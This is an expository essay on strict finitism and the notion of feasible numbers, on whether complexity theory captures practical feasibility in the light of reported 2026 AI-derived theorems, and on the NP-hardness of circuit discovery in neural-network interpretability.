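Boolos's proof rules out 2^200 as the limit in an almost consistent theory, but it doesn't refute Parikh's theorem, which concerned a far larger number. Sazonov gives the limit as a tower of twos, 2^(2^(2^...)), with 2^1000 of them. A tower of five twos already has 19,729 digits. Parikh needed such a large number because lemmas about lemmas shorten proofs even more than doubling does. Sazonov shows that, with abbreviations, a proof of feasible length in Parikh's theory establishes that a tower of 1,000 twos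 is feasible. Friedman (1998), in a message titled *feasibility*, also drew attention to abbreviations, which shorten formulas and therefore proofs.

Parikh's method does produce a theory whose contradiction cannot be reached in practice, but it treats numbers that nobody could count to, including 2^1000, as feasible. For this reason, Sazonov regards it as only a first approximation. Parikh's theorem that every proof of a contradiction is too long also belongs to ordinary mathematics, and its proof freely uses numbers a strict finitist would reject. Arteche argues that this undermines the defence, because if strict finitists may reason briefly about very long proofs, so may their opponents, who can show in a few lines that the contradiction exists. Arteche also doubts that complexity theory can supply the precise notion of feasibility that strict finitists want.

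### Doing without lemmas

Sazonov restricts the logic so that the limit can be a number that does look infeasible. His theory, FEAS, has an axiom that every number is below 2^1024. It allows only "normal" proofs, which never establish a general statement and then apply it as a lemma. Boolos's argument is not normal, because it uses lemmas this way 200 times. Sazonov proves that any normal derivation of a contradiction in FEAS must contain an expression more than 2^1000 symbols long, which no one could write or store.

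Call x a middle number if some feasible number is at least as large as 2^x. In FEAS one can prove that 0 is a middle number, that x + 1 is a middle number whenever x is, and that 1,024 is not. These three results would normally conflict, but a normal proof isn't allowed to take the general statement about x + 1 and apply it 1,024 times. Sazonov says that nobody will ever give a normal proof that even 50 is a middle number. The statement about x + 1 and its negation also both have normal proofs. Sazonov doesn't count this as a contradiction, because the rules forbid combining the two proofs to derive every other statement.

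In such a logic, a person can prove A, and prove that A implies B, without being entitled to conclude B. Implication also stops being transitive. Sazonov finds this less absurd than it sounds, because a baby today will still be a baby in a month, but not in a hundred months. Adding a symbol for the doubling function makes FEAS inconsistent, and the expressions in the proof are only about 1,000 symbols long.

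The ban on lemmas is a serious restriction, because mathematicians use lemmas to keep proofs short enough to follow. Sazonov admits that it seems too strong and also proposes a more liberal system, meant to prevent abbreviations only of the expressions that stand for numbers. Still, FEAS establishes that one can reason formally about feasibility with a limit far below Parikh's. It also shows that the trouble comes from the ordinary practice of proving something once and using it many times.

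### A limit without a name

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to keep the logic unchanged and weaken the limit axiom. We assume only that some infeasible number exists, without naming one, and add that any number smaller than a feasible number is feasible. Kreisel's theorem, named after the logician Georg Kreisel, states that these axioms are consistent with Peano arithmetic and that adding them lets us prove nothing new about ordinary numbers.

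To see why, let $ name the unknown infeasible number, and consider the endless list of statements "$ is greater than 0", "$ is greater than 1", "$ is greater than 2" and so on. Any finite selection from the list can be true, since we can let $ be an ordinary number larger than all those mentioned. By the compactness theorem, a standard result in logic, if every finite part of a list of axioms can be true in some number system, the entire list can be true in one. So there is a number system, called a nonstandard model, that obeys Peano arithmetic and in which $ is larger than every ordinary number. If we let F apply to exactly the ordinary numbers, then 0 is feasible, adding 1 to a feasible number always gives a feasible number, and $ is not feasible.

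Boolos's lemmas still prove F(2^200), but this causes no contradiction here because no axiom rules it out. Rotman's "non-Euclidean arithmetic" uses a similar limit, also written $, at the unknown point where counting would fail. Rotman cares more that the limit exists than where it lies.

This gives strict finitists a fully consistent theory, whereas Parikh's contains a contradiction that nobody reaches. But its axioms prove that each number we can write down is feasible, including 2^200 and Bernays's 67^(257^729), so they can't express the complaint that started the discussion. Arteche adds that nonstandard models contain a complete copy of the infinite series 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the usual proof of compactness also relies on infinite constructions. A strict finitist who appeals to Kreisel's theorem therefore has to accept or rebuild the mathematics they set out to avoid.

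### Was Dummett right?

The philosopher Ofra Magidor defended strict finitism against Dummett in papers of 2007 and 2012. Montessori (2018), in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, finds that some of Magidor's objections fail, but that enough succeed to block Dummett's argument that the view is incoherent. Magidor also considers whether strict finitism has an advantage in dealing with the paradox of the heap. Most people who meet the paradox think that its premises are true and its conclusion is false, but hardly any theory of vagueness lets them say both. A strict finitist perhaps can, by denying that a chain of reasoning too long to carry out is a valid argument.

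Magidor concludes that this position is consistent, given reasonable assumptions about the strict finitist's logic, though the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. Boolos's version of the argument is short enough to carry out, so a strict finitist who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion cannot object only to its length.

Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, also uses nonstandard models, but to explain vague words in general. In the model above, $ − 1, $ − 2 and so on are all still larger than every ordinary number, so there is no smallest infeasible number and no largest feasible one. Adding 1 to a feasible number never makes it infeasible, yet the two kinds of number are distinct. The account uses ordinary logic without degrees of truth, and it implies neither a sharp boundary nor a failure of the successor axiom.

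That is a better account of "feasible" than Dummett thought possible, but it requires infinitely many numbers. If we want to call a number such as 2^200 infeasible, the account also has to treat it as though it lay beyond all the ordinary numbers. This may be acceptable as an explanation of how people use a vague word, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that infinite collections don't exist. The link between vagueness and infinity has since become a subject of its own. In *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, Dean and Sanders (2025) find that one version of the sorites, about continuous change, depends on a non-constructive assumption about real numbers. A strict finitist could reject that assumption, but this wouldn't resolve Wang's paradox, which doesn't depend on it.

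### What is left of "feasible"

Strict finitists still have no agreed theory. In April 2025, Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, brought some of them together with physicists, set theorists and other logicians at a conference he described to Quanta Magazine as "an exercise in patience for everyone". The participants had different motivations and did not agree on what the logic should be. Clarke-Doane thinks mathematicians dismiss the view because it seems hopeless, not because they have good arguments against it. Some supporters don't want a foundation anyway. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University, who rejects infinity outright, prefers to rewrite calculus piece by piece with small finite steps.

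The everyday notion of feasibility is vague, but it is usable without a complete theory because it has clear cases. For Sazonov, 2^10 is surely feasible, 2^1000 is not, and 2^100 is open to argument. Still, the attempts to rescue the notion, which failed or only partly succeeded, are a reason to be careful about long chains of small steps that each look harmless.

Proposed bounds differ widely because feasibility is relative to an agent. In the Columbia conference talk *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) looked for explicit bounds, starting from facts about human limits, such as the roughly seven things a person can hold in working memory. Kornai suggested an upper limit of 10^40 or less for the mathematical universe, using reasoning described in the slides as "highly speculative". This is far below the 10^96 that Rotman allowed an ideal computer. Sazonov insists that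 2^1000 is infeasible whatever the technology, which seems right, but concedes that lower limits may depend on the computers available. In 1995 Sazonov judged 2^64 to be intuitively infeasible, but a computer that performs 10^18 operations a second can now perform 2^64 operations in about 18 seconds.

Gorbow and Linnebo count this dependence against strict finitism, since what is "small" would then depend on parochial facts about what kind of creatures we are. They propose replacing any fixed limit with polynomial time. Their view avoids Wang's paradox, because adding 1 is always allowed. But polynomial time is asymptotic, so it can't settle whether any single number or task is feasible. Sazonov had anticipated this difficulty in the chess example. A theory of this kind might apply to an n × n board as n grows, but he asked, "However, what about 8 × 8?" Someone who wants to know whether they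 can finish a particular job needs the parochial facts.

A judgement that something is infeasible usually depends on the methods people know. Clarke-Doane asked whether there is any fact about the primality of a number too large for anyone to test, and Kornai's slides discuss the example D = 10^(10^11 + 1) + 1. D has about 10^11 digits, and Kornai estimates that the best general primality test takes roughly the sixth power of the number of digits, or 10^66 steps. Even at one step per Planck time, this would take 1.7 million billion years. But a short argument shows that D is not prime. Since 10 is one less than 11, an odd power of 10 is always one less than a multiple of 11. The exponent 10^11 + 1 is odd, so D is divisible by 11.

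## Does complexity theory tell us what can be done in practice?

The general primality test would need 10^66 steps to decide whether Kornai's number D is prime, but complexity theory usually counts it as efficient because it runs in polynomial time. This standard is the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed in the 1960s: a problem is feasible if and only if some method solves it in polynomial time. If the thesis held for real machines and budgets, it would give strict finitists the precise notion of feasibility they lack, and a proof that no polynomial-time method can find a certain kind of explanation would give a laboratory good reason to stop looking for one.

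### Why polynomial time?

The most persuasive argument for the thesis is about how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. If a method takes n³ steps, a computer 1,000 times faster can solve problems ten times as large in the same time. If it takes 2^n steps, the faster computer only increases the largest manageable n by about 10, because 2^10 is 1,024.

Polynomial time is also convenient to reason about. If one polynomial-time program uses another as a subroutine, the combination still runs in polynomial time. The choice of computer makes little difference to whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time, since ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Quantum computers may be an exception.

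In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the thesis that polynomial-time methods are practical and exponential-time methods are not. It works best as a rule of thumb, since counterexamples are easy to invent. A method that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but needs about 10^30 steps when n is only 2, while one that takes 1.0001^n steps is exponential but needs only about 22,000 when n is 100,000. The usual defence is that running times like these seldom come up in problems people want to solve.

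### Chess in constant time

Arteche argues that strict finitists can't use complexity theory to make feasibility precise, partly because the theory relies on the endless series of whole numbers, which they reject. One of its basic results, the time hierarchy theorem, is that a computer can solve more problems in n² steps than in n, more in n³ than in n², and so on without end. If counting stopped at Rotman's unknown limit $, this hierarchy would stop at n^$. A strict finitist may not mind, because nobody can picture a problem that needs n^78 steps. But they would have to either rebuild the theory with fewer numbers or treat infinity as a useful fiction, which would make them hard to tell apart from ordinary finitists.

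Strict finitists might also appeal to theorems about the length of proofs. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that in Resolution, a simple system of logical rules, any proof that n pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n − 1 holes has a length that grows exponentially with n. Arteche replies that people have no trouble with this statement, because they can prove it for every n by induction, which Resolution can't do. Haken's theorem therefore limits one method of proof, and people can get around the limit by using another.

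Arteche's chess example is a problem for anyone who uses the thesis, not just strict finitists. There are about 10^120 possible games on an ordinary board. A machine that examined 10^18 games a second would need 10^102 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But the board has a fixed size, so 10^120 is a constant. Complexity theorists therefore say that whether White can force a win is a constant-time problem, the easiest kind. They call chess hard only when it is played on an n × n board and n increases. Allowing only feasible constants would repair the definition, but that would require a theory of feasible numbers, which strict finitists have so far failed to agree on.

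Arteche concludes that complexity theory is mainly about whether a problem has structure that a method can exploit, and that the talk of time and memory is largely a historical accident. For example, you can tell whether a round trip on a map can use every road exactly once by checking that the roads are connected and that an even number of them meet at each town. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a round trip that visits every *town* exactly once, and that problem is NP-hard. The two problems differ in their mathematical structure, regardless of how fast computers are.

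This seems right about the large classes such as P and NP. It goes too far if it means that the theory has no bearing on how much computation a problem takes, because finding structure is often what makes a computation feasible. For example, the question about D took three lines to answer using divisibility by 11. But a theorem can establish that there is some structure to exploit without reducing the work in any real computation.

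### The exponential time hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list, where each rule involves at most three switches. One rule might require switch 5 to be off unless switch 2 or switch 9 is on. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 switches (*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, 2026).

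Better methods have existed for decades. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 whose running time grows like 1.618^n, or about 2^(0.69n). For 100 switches, this reduces 10^30 steps to roughly 10^21. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi stated the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under this hypothesis, such improvements have a limit, because every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest lists of rules, for some fixed and perhaps small δ > 0.

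In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that ETH is false. OpenAI's algorithm also counts how many settings obey the rules, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Aaronson (2026), in a post under *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, gave the algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n grows with n, the exponent eventually falls below δn for any fixed δ > 0.

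However, √(log n) grows extremely slowly. Suppose the exponent is C × n/√(log₂ n) for some constant C. It is smaller than n, the exponent for trying every combination of switches, only when √(log₂ n) is greater than C. If C were 10, n would have to exceed 2^100, and no computer could store a list of rules about that many switches.

The actual threshold is far higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every setting. For the version that achieves the bound in OpenAI's main theorem, the input needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules), a number with 39,457 digits. For the simpler version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. So the algorithm OpenAI used to refute the hypothesis is an exhaustive search on every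 input that could fit in a computer's memory.

Better engineering may not close a gap this wide. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method would beat the best earlier ones. Using a simplified estimate of the running time, it finds that no algorithm of the same grid-based type, however well tuned, gains any advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. An algorithm based on a different idea could still do better.

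Shiva Kintali's simplified proof, which Cook quotes, makes it easier to see how a theorem can be true and have no effect on any computation. For every ε > 0, it gives an algorithm that takes at most

C_ε × (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) × 2^(εn)

steps, where m is the number of rules. Choosing a smaller ε improves the last factor, but the constants C_ε and c_ε depend on ε, and the statement puts no limit on how large they become.

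### Small exponents and explicit bounds

A few weeks earlier, a smaller improvement had overturned another long-standing belief. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and researchers had conjectured that no method could lower the exponent below 2. On 5 October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams posted an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps and whose crucial idea came from an Anthropic model. They also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

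The new method reduces the number of steps from n² to n^1.9992, which is a saving of a factor of n^0.0008. For a list of a trillion numbers, this factor is 1.022, so the new method would be slower than the old one if each of its steps took 3% longer. The list would need 2^1250 entries for the number of steps to be halved. Aaronson wrote that month that he knew of no direct practical implications of the recent AI results in mathematics. He reasonably expected that people who understood the ideas behind them would find some, but that expectation concerns future algorithms.

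Some theorems do apply at ordinary sizes. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, mentioned an unnamed breakthrough "related to modern AI itself". Judging by the date, they probably meant OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in running a neural network. The usual method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications. OpenAI had reduced the exponent to 9/4 in October, and on 24 November it proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised that a lower limit had been proved than by its value, because he had expected such a proof to be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP.

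This lower limit comes with an explicit constant, so we can calculate it for tables of a size someone might use today. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on Fortnow's blog (2026), reports that any computation using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, that is 500 million. The usual method takes a trillion, which is 2,000 times as many. The limit doesn't cover methods that work directly on the binary digits.

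### Worst cases and typical cases

Even a bound that held at ordinary sizes could mislead, because a proof that 3-SAT is hard would show only that every method is slow on some lists of rules. Programs called SAT solvers can often handle lists of rules about thousands of switches, because rules from practical tasks tend to have regularities the solvers can use. Fortnow points out that P could differ from NP while SAT solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

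Even if P equals NP, the polynomial-time method for solving NP problems might be too slow for anyone to use. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer, told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, but not necessarily broken in practice.

How much worst-case hardness matters depends on who chooses the input. A company scheduling its deliveries can ignore hard cases that never occur. Encryption, by contrast, must resist attack for almost every randomly generated key, so a proof that a few keys are hard to break would do little to show that it is secure. A researcher who wants to explain one trained network is more like the company, because only that network has to be manageable.

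People who use a method can also accept a small chance of error. Arteche gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. A polynomial-time test that is always correct exists, but people prefer faster tests that use random choices and very occasionally give the wrong answer. The time needed to answer the same question therefore depends on how certain the answer has to be.

### Results that depend on an unproved assumption

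Many statements that a problem is hard have the form "if this hypothesis is true, no fast method exists". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of published lower bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Those results are still correct as conditional statements, but they no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard.

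The damage may be limited. Brunner and colleagues propose relying on an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n raised to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. Researchers can still derive lower bounds from it in the usual way, but the bounds are slightly weaker.

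Refuting ETH also didn't speed up every problem that researchers had considered exponentially hard. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems of choosing points in a network that must be connected to one another. A natural way to translate such a problem into 3-SAT turns n points into roughly n log n switches. With that many switches, the new running time has an exponent of about n√log n, which is larger than the exponent of n for trying every set of points.

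In October OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard. Results that had depended on the conjecture now depend only on P ≠ NP. Before that month, there was no obvious way to tell which of these assumptions would turn out to be true.

### VP, VNP and the status of P versus NP

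On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture that complexity theorists had long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP. The conjecture compares two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more products, but the only difference is still that the determinant subtracts some of them. The subtractions allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in polynomial time.

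In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, at least for algebraic circuits, which compute an answer by adding and multiplying and can reuse intermediate results. VP is roughly the class of formulas with polynomial-size circuits, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Anthropic's proof that they differ shows that the permanent of an n × n table needs a circuit of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the best known circuits have size around 2^n.

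This lower bound grows faster than any polynomial, but again it exceeds a given polynomial only when n is large enough. With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, it equals n^((log₂ n)^(1/3)). For a 100 by 100 table of numbers, that is under 6,000 operations, fewer than the 10,000 numbers in the table. It doesn't overtake n^10 until n reaches 2^1000, which Sazonov gave as an example of a certainly infeasible number. The theorem answers Valiant's question, but it doesn't show that computing a particular permanent is infeasible.

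It also doesn't settle P versus NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, which can inspect individual digits and make decisions based on them. Fortnow's blog gives an example of the difference. Deciding whether a logical circuit can ever output "true" is NP-hard, but there is a quick randomised test for the corresponding algebraic question, which is whether a circuit's formula is ever anything but zero. The test essentially consists of trying some random numbers.

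P versus NP remains open, and two experts on it disagree about how soon it will be settled. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". On 3 December, Fortnow wrote that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a human or a machine. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, from June, Fortnow had suggested first trying to prove that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm, and predicted that people would fail at that too.

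Both think that P and NP differ. Aaronson lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96% after the proof about VP and VNP. Such small changes seem appropriate even for such large results, since neither bears directly on whether P and NP differ. Forecasts about when a proof will arrive deserve less trust. In October, Fortnow's co-blogger, Bill Gasarch, discussed whether 9/4 might be the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication. He admitted afterwards that it had never occurred to him that someone would prove it.

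### An attack on encryption that nobody can run

The security of most encryption also depends on unproved assumptions. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers can, and a large one could break existing public-key systems. Governments and companies are therefore moving to "post-quantum" systems, many of which use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and breaking the encryption amounts to finding a grid point close to a given position. The main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which keeps the keys short. Web browsers and messaging apps already use ML-KEM.

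On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, its running time is n^(O(log n)), which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

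Both standards use n = 256. Substituting this into n^(log₂ n) gives 2^64, a number of operations that an ordinary supercomputer can perform in seconds. This greatly understates the work required, because the formula leaves out constants and a factor in the exponent that grows with the number of components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers, some of whom Anthropic had consulted beforehand, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. At these sizes, the new attack needs far more computation than previously known attacks, which are also impractical.

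The theorem also concerns growth in n, but the standards' designers keep n at 256, much as a chessboard stays at 8 × 8, and increase security by adding components. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, since breaking the older systems would take far fewer quantum resources. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and the US National Security Agency also urged a fast move.

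The theorem is still relevant to practice. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards at the sizes in use. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. In 2022, Aaronson asked why the designers didn't accept longer keys in exchange for a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and he says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

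## How hard is it to find an explanation inside a network?

A network with n components has 2^n subsets, but this alone doesn't make a good circuit hard to find. There are exponentially many ways to connect n towns by road, yet a computer can find the cheapest in polynomial time by exploiting the problem's structure. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked which searches for circuits have such structure, and proved that most of those they considered are NP-hard.

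They studied multi-layer perceptrons, in which each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before, adds a fixed number called a bias, and passes on the result, or 0 if the result is negative. Transformers contain layers of this kind, so the results also matter for finding circuits of neurons in a language model.

### A network made from four friends

The main proof turns a group of people into a network. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all know one another, and Dan knows only Cat. The network has ten neurons: an input neuron, one for each of the four people, one for each of the four friendships, and an output neuron. When the input is 1, each person's neuron passes on a 1. A friendship neuron adds the values of its two people's neurons and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both are present. The output neuron adds the values of the friendship neurons, subtracts 2, and outputs 1 if the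 result is positive and 0 if not. With all the neurons present, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, so the network outputs 1.

A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when we delete all the others. The whole network is itself a sufficient circuit, so the useful task is to find one of limited size. Suppose we allow eight neurons. We have to keep the input and output neurons, which leaves 28 ways to choose six of the other eight. The only choice that works is Ann, Ben, Cat and their three friendships, for which the output neuron gets 3 − 2 = 1. Any sufficient circuit needs three active friendships, which leaves room for only three people, so those three must all be friends with one another.

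The same construction works for groups of any size. A sufficient circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exists exactly when the group contains a clique of k people, meaning k people who all know one another. Finding cliques is NP-hard, so finding small sufficient circuits is NP-hard too. For a clique of 20 among 1,000 people, the circuit would have 212 neurons, and there are about 3.4 × 10^41 possible groups of 20.

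Adolfi and colleagues also analysed other tasks, which the same ten neurons can illustrate:

- Ablation: find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. Removing Cat's neuron is enough, because it silences three friendships. Removing Dan's is not.
- Patching: find a small set of neurons whose activations, copied from a run on one input, produce that run's output on other inputs. The network outputs 0 on input 0, but copying in any three friendship activations from the run on input 1 changes this to 1.
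- Robustness: decide whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons, or fewer, from a chosen group. For the four friendship neurons, it survives one removal but not two.
- Necessary circuit: find a small set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Ann's neuron is such a set by itself, since without Ann only two friendships are left.

### One input or every input

For a single input, anyone can check a proposed sufficient circuit by running it once. The search is therefore in NP, and since it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

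The task changes if the circuit has to match the network on every input. A network with n on/off inputs has 2^n of them, so even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible. The claim now has two layers: *there is* a circuit such that *for every* input, the circuit and the network agree. In symbols, this is

∃C ∀x: C(x) = M(x),

where C is the circuit and M the network. Problems of this form, with a quick test at the end, make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Most experts believe that it is larger than NP. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small sufficient circuit for all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class. Even if a machine could tell us instantly whether a given circuit matched the network on every input, we would still have to search for the right circuit.

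The network in this proof outputs 1 on every input, so its behaviour is easy to describe and predict. It is still hard to find the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest of its neurons that would produce that behaviour. The difficulty comes from requiring the circuit to be as small as possible.

Their results for the main tasks follow. Each task limits the size of the circuit unless its name indicates otherwise.

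| Task | One input or a given list | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, any size | polynomial time | open |
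| Neurons that respond to a given concept | polynomial time | open |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a computer can quickly check a "no" answer. For robustness, the evidence for a "no" is a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. The class #P contains counting problems, which are at least as hard as the corresponding searches. Adolfi and colleagues included counting because a method that guesses is more likely to succeed if there are many good circuits.

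### Approximate answers and shallow networks

Finding a circuit that is nearly as small as possible can also be hard. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out polynomial-time methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, and methods that can come within any chosen percentage of it. They also ruled out three kinds of method that may occasionally give a wrong answer or take too long. These results all depend on P and NP being different or on similar assumptions.

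These results do not rule out every useful method. They allow for one that always finds a sufficient circuit at most ten times as large as the smallest, although for necessary circuits the proofs exclude any such fixed factor. The results also apply to methods that are wrong in a small number of cases. But the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so a method that failed on one network in a thousand would fail too often for the results to apply, and researchers might be very happy with it.

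The search might still be practical if the exponential part of its running time depends only on something that stays small in practice, such as the number of layers. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, k is the small quantity, f is any computable function and c is a constant. For example, Vertex Cover is the problem of choosing k people so that every friendship involves at least one of them. We can take any friendship not yet covered, try each of its two people, and repeat, which means trying about 2^k combinations. For k = 20 that is about a million, however large the group. The obvious method for finding a clique, a set of k people who are all friends with each other, takes about n^k steps, which is 10^60 for 1,000 people and k = 20. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as finding cliques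 in this sense, and experts believe that no such problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

Finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all treated as small. The friendship network shows why shallowness doesn't help, since it has four layers, one input, one output and only weights of 0 or 1, however many people it represents. The search becomes fixed-parameter tractable when the total number of neurons, or the depth and width together, are treated as small, but then the whole network has to be small.

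The number of candidate circuits grows quickly with circuit size. In GPT-2 small, for example, researchers could test every pair of attention heads, but the circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, and there are about 3 × 10^28 sets of that size.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

One search in the table is easy and still returns a circuit. In a minimal sufficient circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, which means that removing it changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if we know at least one breaking point in it. They give an efficient algorithm for finding one:

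1. Put the neurons in any order, and imagine removing them one after another. With none removed the output is right, and with all removed it is wrong.
2. Run the network with the first half of the list removed.
3. If the output is right, continue with the part of the list after that point. If it is wrong, continue with the part before it.
4. Keep halving until two neighbouring points remain, one with the right output and one with the wrong output. The neuron removed between them is a breaking point, and the circuit is everything that was left just before its removal.

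Suppose we remove the ten neurons of the friendship network in the order Cat–Dan, Ann–Ben, Ann–Cat, Ben–Cat, then the four people, and finally the input and output neurons. Removing the first five gives an output of 0. Removing only the first two also gives 0, because only two friendships remain, but removing only the first gives 1. After these three runs, we know that the circuit of nine neurons without Cat–Dan is sufficient, and that also removing Ann–Ben breaks it. In a network with a million neurons, the same search would take about 20 runs.

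The search works even if removing more neurons doesn't make the output steadily worse. It always keeps one point where the output is right and a later one where it is wrong, so the output must change somewhere in between.

However, we don't know whether the other neurons in the circuit are needed. The nine-neuron circuit still contains Dan's neuron, which does nothing now that his only friendship is gone. In a large network, almost the entire circuit could be unnecessary. Removing neurons in a sensible order helps, and researchers can use the weights to choose that order, but there is no guarantee that it will work well. The algorithm also finds a circuit for only one input. Researchers don't yet know whether it is easy to find a quasi-minimal circuit that works for every input, or how hard it is to find a minimal circuit of any size for one input.

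Testing each neuron in turn and deleting those that make no difference does not always produce a minimal circuit. In Niels and Iván's example, this method would keep both of the cancelling nodes.

### Why circuits pass local tests and fail elsewhere

Researchers sometimes find a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour on a test set but fails on other inputs. This can easily happen with a network that outputs 1 if at least one of two switches is on. A circuit that reproduces the output when only the first switch is on can leave out everything connected to the second. It would then give the wrong output when only the second switch is on.

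Adolfi and colleagues say such failures occur because fast methods can carry out only some kinds of search. An automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 tests components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard search problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. We should therefore expect its circuits to reproduce the behaviour on the inputs used. But they may not reproduce it on other inputs, and we should expect them to contain superfluous parts and vary with the method's settings. Adolfi and colleagues say that experiments show all of these problems.

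They acknowledge that this is only part of the explanation. The circuit for the two switches fails because nobody tested it on the second switch, and unlimited computing power would not change that. The complexity results help explain why the obvious remedy, finding a circuit that works on every input, takes so much computation. They proved this gap in difficulty between one input and every input for sufficient circuits, but only conjecture it for the other tasks.

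### Explaining an output by its inputs

Many explanations identify only the features of the input that determined the output, without describing the model's internal parts. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that could change the output if their values were different. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant can learn from a sufficient reason what was enough to cause the rejection, and from a contrastive reason what to change.

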